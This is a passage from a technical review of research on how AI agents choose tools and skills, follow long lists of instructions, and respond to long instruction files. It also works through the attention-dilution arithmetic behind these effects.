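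Similar tools make selection harder, just as similar skills do. Liu, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *ToolScope*, merged overlapping tools and showed the model only the most relevant ones. This improved tool-selection accuracy by 8 to 39% across three models and three benchmarks. In *Beyond Static Tools* (2026), expanding a collection of scientific tools from 100 to 500 did not consistently improve problem-solving. The paper attributes this to near-copies, such as two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions, which push the right tool out of the search results or confuse the model when both appear.

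A shorter list of relevant tools can still include some that the agent shouldn't call yet. If a customer wants a refund, for example, the refund tool is relevant, but the agent must look up the order first. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) therefore proposes showing only the tools needed for the next step, and *ToolMenuBench* (2026) compares this approach with filtering by relevance. The approach needs a machine-readable record of what each tool requires and produces, which skills usually don't have.

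Most of this research is about whether the model picks the right tool, and less of it is about agents that call no tool at all. In a web search task, the model has little choice but to use the tool, because it can't know today's news from memory. A coding agent, however, can usually start work without opening a skill. To study unused tools, researchers would need tasks that a model can attempt with or without the tool, such as long calculations with a calculator available, and would have to count the runs in which the model made no call.

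## Do agents drop instructions when they are given many?

Models follow a smaller share of their instructions as the number grows, and the chance that they follow every one falls much faster. How soon these declines begin depends on the kind of instruction. GPT-5.5 can include thousands of required words in a report, but when given seven rules of mixed kinds, it follows all seven in fewer than half of its answers. Liu and colleagues interpret each skill's description as an instruction to open that skill in a certain situation. On that reading, a longer list of skills gives the agent more instructions.

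### Following each rule and following all of them

Suppose an agent has 80 rules and follows each one 99% of the time, independently of the others. It follows all 80 in about 45% of its answers (0.99^80). If it follows each rule 95% of the time, that falls to under 2% (0.95^80), even though the average answer breaks only four rules. The same answers can therefore score 95% or under 2%, depending on whether researchers count the rules followed or the answers that break none.

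In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) measured how often models follow each rule and how often they follow all of them. They gave models one to ten compatible rules for the same writing tasks. According to Kutomanov's summary, GPT-4o followed 94% of its rules when it had one and 85% when it had ten, while the share of answers that followed every rule fell from 94% to 21%. If the rate per rule had stayed at 94%, that share would still have fallen to 0.94^10, or 54%, because each added rule is another chance to fail. At a rate of 85%, the same calculation gives 20%, close to the observed 21%. Of the 73 points lost, about 40 therefore come from having more rules to follow and 33 from the drop in the rate per rule.

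A program checked these answers and passed 21% of those with ten rules. When Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o judge them, it passed 66%, so studies that use a model as the judge can miss much of the decline.

### From 500 required words to 5,000

For the IFScale benchmark, published in July 2025 in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues asked 20 models to write a business report that included every word on a list of 10 to 500 words. With 500 words, even the best model included only 68%. As the lists got longer, reasoning models such as o3 included nearly every word up to a certain number and then got worse quickly, GPT-4.1 declined steadily, and GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy early.

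Those results are out of date for strong models. In May 2026, Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring agents, repeated the test and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. The older models still available performed much as before, but newer ones included all 500 words, so Arize extended the list. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at around 750 and left out nearly half at 2,000. With 5,000 words, Claude Opus 4.7 included about half and GPT-5.5 included 99%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did very well up to 5,000.

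Beyond those lengths, the models often failed in other ways. Gemini used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report, and GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and said the request was impractical. An answer that includes 99% of 5,000 requested words still omits 50, so it can score very well without following every instruction.

Arize concludes that developers can now put long, detailed instructions in a single skill file, but cautions that following instructions to include words is only a proxy for following other kinds of instruction. Tests with more varied rules suggest this caution is justified.

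### Rules of different kinds

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, July 2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for writing a short essay. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, a set number of paragraphs, a required first word, a required closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or forbade particular words. By 80 rules, almost no essay followed them all.

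Multiplication explains only part of this. The table compares the observed share of fully compliant answers with the share expected if each model's rate per rule stayed the same as with 10 rules. Claude Sonnet 5's share with 10 rules was 93.8%, so its expected share with 80 rules is 0.938^8, or 60%.

| Model | 10 rules, observed | 40 rules, expected | 40 rules, observed | 80 rules, expected | 80 rules, observed |
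|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 77% | 24% | 60% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 71% | 31% | 51% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 52% | 12% | 27% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 28% | 10% | 8% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 12% | 9% | 1% | 1% |

Four of the five models did clearly worse than multiplication predicts. The true gap is probably larger, because the five fixed rules are the hardest. The rules Eliav added to lengthen the list were easier, so the average rate per rule should have risen. For the same reason, Qwen 27B's close match may hide a real decline.

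Each added word made the others harder to place, because all the required words had to fit into one short essay with a fixed range of lengths. The extra failures therefore don't necessarily mean that the models forgot rules. Some of Gemini's failures occurred because it returned a fragment of its own checking instead of an essay, which it often did when given 40 or more rules as prose or as a table.

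Neither reformatting the list nor moving it prevented the collapse. With 160 rules, moving the list from the system prompt to the user's message raised Claude Haiku's compliance rate by 6.6 percentage points and lowered Gemini's by 8.7, so a harness developer can't assume that one position suits every model.

The largest of these tests used fewer rules of more kinds. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models with one to twelve rules drawn from 36 types, and a program checked every answer. This formula describes the average share of rules followed when there are k of them:

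share followed = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

Each added rule lowers the rate at which models follow each rule to about 92% of its previous value. With eight rules, models followed 41% of them on average and followed all eight in 5.7% of answers. GPT-5.5 did best by a wide margin, but even it followed every rule in fewer than half of its answers once it was given seven. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three rules or fewer.

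Vasileva also checked whether rules interfere with each other. Failures were almost independent, with an average correlation of 0.067 between pairs of rules. Most of the exceptions had a simple cause, such as a wrong number of sentences that broke two rules about sentences at once. This supports the explanation that full compliance collapses mainly because the probabilities of following each rule multiply, but it doesn't explain why the compliance rate per rule falls.

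In Vasileva's results, 5.7% of answers followed all eight rules. That is far more than the under 0.1% expected if each rule were followed independently at the overall average rate of 41%. The average mixes strong models with weak ones and easy rules with hard ones, and the strong models probably account for most of the fully compliant answers.

Models followed some types of rule far more often than others. Averaged over all list lengths, they avoided a forbidden word 90% of the time and included required words 80% of the time, but wrote the required number of paragraphs only 40% of the time. Required words are therefore among the easiest instructions to keep as a list grows, which helps explain why GPT-5.5 did so well on IFScale and so much worse here.

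### When rules get in each other's way

Some lists of instructions are impossible to follow in full. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) drew between one and 20 rules at random from a pool of 22 and measured the share that each model followed.

| Model | 1 rule | 5 rules | 16 rules | 20 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 83% | 62% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 82% | 54% | 43% |
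| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 85% | 26% | 20% |

The fall is partly due to rules that contradict each other. The pool contains 15 pairs of rules that no answer can satisfy together, such as a limit of 50 words and a minimum of 150. A list of five rules contains 0.65 of these pairs on average, and a list of 20 contains about 12. Because the rates are per rule, they don't fall merely because a longer list gives more chances to break at least one rule.

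Nine of the 15 pairs involve a rule that requires valid JSON, a strict data format that doesn't allow things like Markdown headings. A list of 20 rules includes the JSON rule 91% of the time, along with about eight of the nine rules it conflicts with. A model that obeys the JSON rule can then follow at most about 59% of the list. The results for 20 rules are therefore poor evidence of how many instructions a model can keep track of, and the results for five rules are more informative.

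Rules can also clash without contradicting each other. Of the 216 pairs of rules that a single answer could satisfy, about 12% failed together more often than their separate failure rates predict. For one such pair, a model never wrote exactly five bullet points and included a section on assumptions in the same answer.

Anand and Chattaraj then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the lists to group related rules and state which rule takes priority in a conflict. As a result, on lists of eight or more rules, the share followed rose by 11 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 3 for Gemini, but did not clearly change for Sonnet itself.

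In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) first removed contradictory pairs of instructions, but models still followed a smaller share of the instructions as their number rose from two to ten. Llama 3.3 70B, the best of five open models, fell from 88% to 66%. The researchers attribute part of the drop to "soft conflicts" between instructions that are hard, but possible, to follow together.

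To measure these conflicts, they gave the model two rules at a time and counted the answers that broke at least one. A list's conflict score is the sum of these counts over all its pairs, divided by the number of rules. The average score rose from 0.24 for two rules to 2.03 for ten, and lists with higher scores had lower compliance rates.

The score rises because a longer list has more pairs of rules that might clash, not because the average pair is harder to follow. In a list of two, each rule belongs to one pair, while in a list of ten it belongs to nine. Dividing the ten-rule score of 2.03 by nine gives 0.23, almost the same as the score for two rules. The score also counts ordinary failures as conflicts, because a rule that the model usually breaks will appear to conflict with every other rule. Anand and Chattaraj avoid this by comparing each pair with the two rules' separate success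 rates.

In a programming test by Harada and colleagues, as Kutomanov recounts it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines of code within 79 characters 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 2% of the time when it had five others to follow as well. One of the five required the code to include a copy of the MIT License, a standard legal notice. A model that pastes the notice with long lines breaks the limit every time. If that is what happened, the problem is a conflict between those two rules, and the developer could fix it by exempting the notice from the limit.

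### Separating number from length

Prompt length is unlikely to explain the decline in the tests with mixed rules, even though each added rule makes the prompt longer. Eliav also hid facts in long texts and asked the same five models to find them. They answered at least 98% of these questions correctly with up to 64,000 tokens of text, many times the length of 80 short rules. Finding one fact is easier than following every rule in a list, but the result shows that the models could reliably read prompts of that length.

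Anand and Chattaraj tested the effect of length more directly by padding the text of 20 rules without adding any rules. The share of rules followed changed little for GPT-5-mini (from 20% to 21%) and Gemini (from 45% to 48%), but fell from 63% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet's share dropped nearly as much when they changed only the order of the rules, so length may not have caused the first drop.

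Kutomanov's own experiment in *Instruction Capacity* most cleanly separates the effect of the number of rules from other factors. The model copies a text of random words, and each rule is to replace one word with another. The rules can't conflict, and Kutomanov could vary the number of rules, the length of the text and the share of words to replace independently. He estimated that GPT-4o mini could handle 37 or 38 rules before its accuracy per replacement fell below 95%. When every word needed replacing, the limit was 18 or 19.

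That experiment tested only GPT-4o mini, which is an old model. In November, *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026) extended the test to seven models from three developers and revised the method. The estimated limits ranged from 10 to 36 rules, with a required accuracy of only 50%. GPT-4o mini was one of the seven, so its estimated limit fell even though the standard was easier. The exact numbers depend on the statistical method, so they don't show how many rules a developer can safely write.

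The newer version also separates three errors the model can make: losing its place in the text, making the wrong replacement, and changing a word that no rule covers. Losing its place is a copying problem with no obvious counterpart in choosing skills. Changing a word that no rule covers is more like opening a skill that the task doesn't need.

### Rules in real agent prompts

Real prompts contain fewer artificial combinations but more rules that apply only in certain circumstances. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) collected 707 prompts based on 50 real agents. Each combines a system prompt with a user's request, and they average 1,723 words and 11.9 rules. The table gives the share of rules that each model followed, then the share of prompts in which it followed every rule, for four of the models.

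| Model | Unconditional rules | Conditional rules | Rules about tools | Every rule in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.8% | 37.5% | 43.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 35.1% | 43.2% | 26.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.3% | 36.9% | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.1% | 41.4% | 44.4% | 22.2% |

Models did worst on conditional rules. To find out why, the researchers removed the condition from the ones that models had broken and retested them as rules that always applied. In more than 30% of cases the model now succeeded, which suggests that it had misjudged whether the condition was met. In the rest it still failed, so judging the condition was not the only difficulty.

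Many of the tool errors were also failures to act. The most common errors were using a forbidden tool and leaving out a required one, and reasoning models left out required tools more often than other models did. Qi and colleagues suggest that reasoning models rely more on what they already know, but they did not test this. Their explanation resembles one proposed reason why agents skip skills.

Independent failures can't explain the last column of the table. GPT-4o followed 58.5% of rules overall. If its failures were independent, it would follow all six applicable rules only 4% of the time, and all twelve almost never. It followed every rule in 26% of prompts, so its failures must have been concentrated in some prompts. For real prompts, multiplying the average rate by itself once for each rule can therefore make full compliance look much rarer than it is.

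All these models are old. The closest recent study is *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026), which tested twelve newer models on 60 coding tasks with 25 to 35 rules each. The rules came from the places a coding agent normally reads, including project files, tool descriptions and skill descriptions. Claude Opus 4.7 followed 86% of the rules that applied, and the weakest model followed 72%. Conditional rules were no longer the ones models followed least, at 80% compared with 76% for plain commands and prohibitions.

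The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure progress. The scores in *Harness-IF* are also uncertain, because a language model helped judge 87% of the results, and a second judge agreed with it only 62% of the time in a small check. Every task had a similar number of rules, so the benchmark can't show whether agents follow rules more reliably when given fewer.

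All twelve models scored 4 to 7 points below their overall scores on rules that went against what they would otherwise do. An instruction to open a skill is often such a rule, because a coding agent usually starts by reading or editing code. In a separate test with nine older models, Huang and colleagues put contradictory rules in different places. Agents gave priority to the system prompt, the project file and the user's request, then to tool descriptions, and last to skill descriptions. A rule in a project file that points away from a skill will therefore probably outweigh the skill's description. That ranking is an average over only four pairs of rules, and three of the nine models did not follow it exactly.

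### How far a required word resembles a skill

IFScale is a poor substitute for testing whether an agent opens the skills it needs, because every word on an IFScale list applies and the model can put it anywhere in the report it writes. An agent with skills has to work out which few descriptions apply and then open those skills early enough to affect the work.

In Arize's test, Gemini 3.1 Pro could include nearly all of several thousand required words. But in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, it opened fewer than half of the relevant skills once the list held 1,000 distractors. Evidently, an agent that can keep track of a long list won't necessarily act on the right entries while it is doing something else.

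The calculation for 80 rules doesn't carry over to 80 skills either. If a task needs two of them, the agent has to act on two descriptions and leave the other 78 alone. If each skill correctly left unopened counted as a rule followed, an agent that never opened any skill would score 97.5%. Skill recall avoids this problem because it counts only the skills the task needs.

Planning also seems to help agents use skills more than it helps them follow rules about form. Vasileva had three models plan before writing, and this did not consistently increase the number of rules they could follow. But when Liu and colleagues told agents to plan their use of skills, the agents were much less likely to open no skills. A model must follow a rule about word length until the end of its answer, whereas an agent can open a skill in a single action at the start. A reminder may therefore help agents use skills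 they would otherwise miss, even where it does little to help them follow rules about form.

Kutomanov's replacement rules are closer to skills in one respect, since each applies only where a certain word appears. But the model can recognise that word exactly, while a request about a forgotten language setting may never mention the headers that the relevant skill describes. A better test would give an agent many conditional instructions, only a few of which apply, word the conditions differently from the request, and keep the total length fixed. Researchers would count both the instructions the agent missed and those it followed when it shouldn't have.

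## Does long, detailed text crowd out a short instruction?

In the most direct test so far, agents followed a one-line rule about as often in a 500-line file as in a 25-line file. This gives little support to the worry, common among developers, that an agent will overlook a short instruction surrounded by long, detailed text. But the result may not extend to skills, because the rule applied to every function the agent wrote, whereas an agent has to judge whether a skill applies before opening it.

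Long text could compete with a short instruction in several ways. Suppose a project has the header skill and a long CLAUDE.md. The skill's description could get lost among the file's hundreds of lines on other subjects. The file could contradict the skill, for instance with an instruction to read only the server's code. Or it could explain the server's request handling so thoroughly that opening the skill seems unnecessary, even though only the skill covers a header that arrives twice. Researchers have tested the first two possibilities with simple rules. No published study seems to have tested directly whether text that appears to answer the task stops agents from opening a skill.

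### One rule in files of different lengths

McMillan ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions, each with one of five programming tasks, for *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026). In most sessions, CLAUDE.md told the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked", supposedly for an internal audit. A program checked each function for the comment. It appeared in none of the 1,669 functions from sessions without the file, so its presence is good evidence that the agent was following the rule.

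The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 50 sessions and about 500 functions per condition. The last row of the table combines several conditions.

| What McMillan changed | Versions | Functions that followed the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Length of CLAUDE.md | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Lines 2, 63, 128, 187 and 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
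| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone; with AGENTS.md; with AGENTS.md and two more CLAUDE.md files in subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting rule in AGENTS.md | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, nor were the effects of the combinations McMillan tested, such as a long file with the rule in the middle. The shortest file had the lowest rate, the opposite of what crowding out would produce.

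McMillan calculated Bayes factors to tell whether there was no effect or the test was too weak to find one. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, and a value below 1 means they fit no effect better. The factor was 0.096 for file length and 0.053 for the contradicting rule, so the data fit no effect about 10 and 19 times better. These values depend on how large an effect the researcher expects in advance, but they stayed below 0.23 under every assumption McMillan tried.

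The results for position and number of files have no such support. The rate was 5.9 percentage points lower with the rule on the last line than near the top, with a margin of error of about 5.9 points either way, so the true drop could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 12 points. The 6-point drop with extra files in subfolders is similarly uncertain. McMillan's claim that these results rule out effects larger than about 6 points is therefore too strong. Putting a rule at the top of a single file is still a sensible precaution.

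The files were also fairly short compared with the rest of the context. McMillan estimates that 250 lines come to 2,000 or 3,000 tokens, so the longest file, at 500 lines, probably had 4,000 to 6,000. Lee and colleagues found that Claude Code sent about 19,000 tokens before any instruction file, although they used a newer model. If the amount was similar here, the 25-line file was a small part of a long context, and the 500-line file made that context only about a quarter longer. The experiment can't show what happens with the 5,000-line files that McMillan says some large projects have.

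### When the surrounding text disagrees

The contradicting rule told the agent to keep function bodies clean and add no comments inside them except documentation. Agents wrote the marker just as often when this rule was in the context. That may be because the marker rule was more specific, used the word "MUST" and came with a reason, so an agent could treat the marker as an exception to a general preference.

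A contradiction could do more harm to a skill than to McMillan's rules, which were both in project files. Huang and colleagues found that agents usually put a project file's instructions ahead of a skill's description, so a sentence in CLAUDE.md such as "Do not load extra documentation" might keep an agent from opening the header skill. Lee and colleagues plan 4,800 trials with discouraging or contradictory instructions, which will test this more directly.

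Contradictions can also require extra reasoning even when the agent resolves them correctly. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes internal Claude Code sessions in which one request contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Claude could generally work out what the user wanted, but had to think more carefully first.

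### Compliance within a session

The task made a much larger difference than the file's length or layout.

| Task | Functions per session | Functions that followed the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Add a page that reports whether the server is running | 1.0 | 82.6% |
| Write a reusable button | 1.2 | 84.4% |
| Add a login system | 16.0 | 72.7% |
| Build an analytics page | 15.0 | 71.3% |
| Reorganise an existing sidebar | 17.5 | 45.1% |

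Agents followed the rule 26 percentage points less often in the sidebar task than in the analytics task, although they wrote a similar number of functions in each. Only the sidebar task mainly involved changing existing code. That may explain the gap, but one such task isn't enough to show it, because the tasks also differed in other ways.

Compliance also varied by model and project. With the same 250-line file, Opus 4.6 followed the rule in 54.9% of functions, compared with 67.7% for Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet's rate fell to 56.7% in a second, larger project. Opus 4.7 reached 82.0%, but it ran in a newer version of Claude Code with different reasoning settings, and in a quarter of its sessions it responded with a question instead of code.

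The agent also followed the rule less often as sessions went on. With each additional function it wrote, the odds of following the rule (the chance of following it divided by the chance of breaking it) were about 5.6% lower on average. At that rate, an agent that starts with an 80% chance of following the rule would have about a 69% chance ten functions later.

The decline varied by task. The odds fell by about 17% per function in the analytics task and by about 4.5% in the sidebar task. The login task had no overall trend, because compliance fell early and then recovered. McMillan also found a decline with Opus 4.6 and in the second project, but noticed the pattern only during the analysis. An experiment designed to test it should come before anyone relies on the exact figure.

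Agents rarely stopped following the rule for good partway through a session. In the 756 sessions with at least one omission, the first omission typically came at the fourth function, and agents still followed the rule in 55% of later functions. Even in sessions where the agent explicitly mentioned the rule, it left the comment out of 28% of functions.

Compliance also depended on the type of file the agent was writing. In the analytics task, it fell from 98% in the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onward in component files, which define reusable parts of a page, but stayed high in files that define whole pages and layouts. The growing context may contribute to the decline, but it can't fully explain it, because the login task produced about as many functions without an overall drop.

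### From a marker to a skill

If the amount of text alone could make a model miss a short instruction, it should also be able to make the model miss this marker. There is no sign that it did at the lengths McMillan tested. This agrees with the experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which 1,000 unreadable placeholders reduced skill recall far less than 1,000 readable skill entries did.

However, following the marker rule is much easier than deciding to open a skill. The rule applies to every function, so the agent doesn't have to judge whether it is relevant. Following it adds one line of code and doesn't change how the agent does the job. Markers already in the code may also prompt the agent to write more, whereas an unopened skill adds nothing to the agent's work that could prompt its use.

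The timing also differs. An agent ideally opens a skill once, before it starts on the code. The nearest counterpart is the first function in each session, but first functions make up only about a tenth of the data in each condition, so a longer file could make agents more likely to miss the rule at the start without changing the overall rate much. In the two tasks that usually produced a single function, which are the closest match, agents missed the rule about one time in six.

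There is better evidence that agents still follow instructions to use particular tools when those instructions are in a long file. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues studied how instruction files affect coding agents in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026). The files written by developers averaged 641 words. Agents used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task on average when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. For tools specific to one project, the figures were 2.5 and fewer than 0.05. Part of the difference may come from the projects themselves, since a project that relies on uv is more likely to mention it. But agents also used such tools more on the same tasks when they had an instruction file.

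### Longer instructions and better results

Long text may not help an agent finish its task, even if it doesn't hide a short instruction. Gloaguen and colleagues tested agents on 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from less familiar ones, using four models: Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 mini in Codex, and Qwen3-30B-Coder in Qwen Code. Instruction files the agents generated lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the first set and about 2 points on the second. Files written by the projects' developers, which existed only for the second set, raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones.

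Generated files raised costs by 20 to 23%, and the developers' files raised them by up to 19%, because agents ran more tests and explored more of the code. Neither cost nor success clearly depended on the file's length, which suggests that the extra cost came from following the instructions rather than from reading a long text.

Results for skills point in a similar direction. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) compared 18 combinations of model and harness with and without skills. On the benchmark's current set of 87 tasks, skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was smallest for the longest skills.

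| Total length of the task's skills | Gain in points | Passed with skills | Passed without skills | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 19.0 | 56.6% | 37.6% | 22 |
| Standard | 21.5 | 41.2% | 19.8% | 22 |
| Detailed | 14.5 | 53.8% | 39.3% | 38 |
| Comprehensive | 0.7 | 40.0% | 39.3% | 5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that focused skills work better than exhaustive ones. The table is weak evidence for this because each row covers different tasks. The last row covers only five, so a 50-point change in the gain on one task would change the average gain by 10 points. The table also can't show the effect of shortening a comprehensive skill. The researchers call for comparisons with irrelevant text of the same length.

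The number of skills shows a similar pattern. Pass rates rose by 18 or 19 points on tasks with one to three skills, and by 10 points on tasks with four or more. Li and colleagues found that agents usually did open the skills, so much of this difference probably arose after the agents had opened them. On 13 tasks, skills lowered the pass rate, by at most 7.4 points. In the runs they examined, some agents followed a heavier procedure than the task needed, and others gave up a better approach of their own.

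SkillReducer tests the effect of length more directly by comparing original and shortened versions of the same skills. Gao and colleagues classified the passages in 90 skills and found that only 38.5% were rules the agent had to act on. Most of the rest was background, examples and templates. Their program condenses the rules and moves the other material into separate files that the agent can open if needed. Across 600 skills, this shortened the main text by 39% on average.

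The average task score rose from 0.722 to 0.742, a relative gain of 2.8%. Results improved for 25% of the skills and got worse for 14%. Scores rose more for skills from a curated marketplace (0.743 to 0.831) than for community skills (0.713 to 0.724). The marketplace skills were about four times as long, so they may have had more unnecessary text to remove.

This average gain is small and may be partly due to the method. When an agent did worse with a shortened skill, the program restored some of the missing text and retested the skill on the same tasks. In a separate comparison of 50 skills, the originals scored slightly higher than the shortened versions (0.939 against 0.926).

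The program's choice of what to remove mattered more than how much it removed. In another comparison, Gao and colleagues cut 50 skills to the same length in different ways. The score was 0.909 with SkillReducer, 0.791 when they cut off the end and 0.694 when they removed sentences at random. Examples were the riskiest material to move, because some of them contained requirements that the skill stated nowhere else.

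Gao and colleagues also report that the shortened skills caused no failures on SkillsBench, but this is not very reassuring because their agent passed 86 of the 87 tasks without any skills. The best combination tested by Li and colleagues passed 51.5%. Changes to the benchmark are unlikely to explain the gap. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) reports that 79 of the current 87 tasks were already in an earlier 86-task version, although some of them have since changed. Gao and colleagues probably gave their agent an easier form of the test.

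Neither set of results shows whether agents open shorter skills more often. When Gao and colleagues scored the shortened skills on tasks, the agent already had each skill's main text. In SkillsBench, agents had to find and open the skills themselves, but the gains in the table combine the effects of opening a skill and of following it.

### Cutting Claude Code's own prompt

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". The company gave no scores. Thariq Shihipar, who wrote the post, says that older models needed strict rules to prevent bad outcomes and that newer ones can use their judgement. For example, restrictions on comments became an instruction to match the style of the surrounding code.

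Anthropic reports only that results did not get worse after it removed most of the old prompt. If that prompt had been crowding out useful instructions, the results might have improved. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quotes Shihipar as saying that the new models "want a smaller system prompt", which goes further than the published result.

Besides deleting text, Anthropic moved its instructions on code review and on verifying work into skills, and moved advice on using tools into the tools' own descriptions. The agent can still read the review and verification instructions, but only if it opens those skills. Coding evaluations may not show whether it does, because an agent can often write working code without a separate review.

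An earlier change shows that a short instruction can have a large effect even in a long prompt. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to make the model less wordy. Together with other changes to the prompt, it lowered the quality of code from Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew it four days later. The other changes may have contributed, but the new text evidently affected the models despite the amount of older text around it.

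### When the context already seems to answer the task

An agent may read a skill's full description and still not use the skill because it judges that it already has enough information. If agents mostly consult skills for tasks they can't handle alone, as Agent Skills suggests, a thorough instruction file could lower the invocation rate by making the task seem manageable without the skill, even if the file is short. This would matter most when the file covers the general subject and the skill contains the exception.

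The closest evidence concerns how useful overlapping text is. Gloaguen and colleagues found that generated instruction files did not help when projects kept their other documentation, but raised success by 2.7% on average when it was removed. The files therefore seem to have mostly repeated what the agent could already find. This explains why a second source may add little, but it doesn't show whether an agent that has one source will skip the other.

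One model in the study, GPT-5.1 mini, did the opposite. It searched for the instruction files and read them, sometimes more than once, even though their text was already in its context.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared text that is always in the context with text the agent can choose to open. Agents worked with no instruction file, with all of AGENTS.md in the context, or with a set of reference files and a hint to consult them. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 passed 53.3% of runs with no file, 55.6% with AGENTS.md and 55.6% with the reference files. For Codex with GPT-5.5, the figures were 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%. The study used only 15 to 17 tasks, so it had a more than 40% chance of missing even a true difference of 30 points.

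In Khatri's study, one project's AGENTS.md warned that the full set of tests took over 20 minutes. Claude ran the full set 3.67 times per session without the warning, 2.44 times with the file always in the context, and 1.67 times when it could open the same text as a reference file. This comparison covers only a few tasks, so the order could be due to chance. It suggests that a short warning can work whether it is always in the context or in a file the agent can open. But Khatri never gave agents both at once, so the study can't show whether always-present text makes them less likely to open a reference file. Vercel's test of a documentation index, discussed in the next part on calling skills by name, also compares always-present text with a skill.

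SkillBuffBench may come closer. Dong and colleagues plan to let agents choose skills from a library with and without memory of earlier work. An agent with notes from a similar job might think it no longer needs the skill. Opening fewer skills when it has memory would fit this explanation, but the agent might also skip them because the notes actually contain what it needs.

A direct test could use the header task with three instruction files of equal length. The first would cover an unrelated subject. The second would give general advice on reading headers but leave out the project's rule for a header that arrives twice. The third would give the same advice and add that the rule is in the skill. If agents opened the skill less often with the second file than with the first, length could not explain the difference. If the added sentence in the third file brought the rate back up, developers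 could keep their detailed files and state what each one leaves out.

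## How much does attention dilution explain?

Attention dilution is the fall in the share of attention a passage receives as more text competes with it. It follows from the arithmetic that language models use to combine information, and it could weaken the influence of a skill's description in a long context. But the amount of text explains only a small part of the drop in skill use that Liu and colleagues found with long lists. Text that looks like a useful skill does far more harm. Some of that harm may come through attention, but how much is uncertain because no published study seems to have measured attention in runs where an agent missed a skill.

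### How attention works

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers and updates these lists in a series of layers. Attention is the step in each layer that brings in information from other tokens. The header skill's description may be thousands of tokens before the agent's next action, and it can affect that action only through attention.

Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, set out the calculation. A head turns the current token into a query, and turns each token it can draw on into a key and a value. All of these are lists of numbers. The head multiplies the query and a key number by number and adds up the results. The total is that token's score, which is high when the query and the key match well. A function called softmax then converts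 the scores into weights:

weight of token i = e^(score of token i) / (sum of e^(score) over all tokens)

Finally, the head multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results.

Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Raising e to these powers gives 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 11.1. Dividing each by that total gives weights of 67%, 24% and 9%, which always sum to 100%. Adding a fourth token with a score of 0 raises the total to 12.1 and lowers the first token's weight to 61%, although its score hasn't changed.

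### How longer text dilutes attention

The header skill's name and description come to about 30 tokens. Suppose that each of them scores d points higher than every other token in the context, and that the n other tokens all have the same score. If that score is 0, each of the others adds e^0, or 1, to the sum, and each relevant token adds e^d. With k relevant tokens, their combined share of the attention is:

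share = k·e^d / (k·e^d + n)

With k = 30 and d = 5, the numerator is 30 × 148.4, or about 4,452. The share then depends only on how much other text there is.

| Other tokens | Share for the 30 relevant tokens when d = 5 | Value of d that would keep the share at 69% |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 69% | 5.0 |
| 20,000 | 18% | 7.3 |
| 200,000 | 2% | 9.6 |

The description keeps its share of attention only if e^d grows as fast as n. If the other text grows a hundredfold, d must rise by ln 100, or about 4.6.

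This is a simplified picture of a single attention head. In a real context, the other tokens' scores vary, and a few high-scoring tokens can reduce the description's share of attention more than thousands of low-scoring ones. A model also has many heads in many layers, and some may give the description much more attention than others do.

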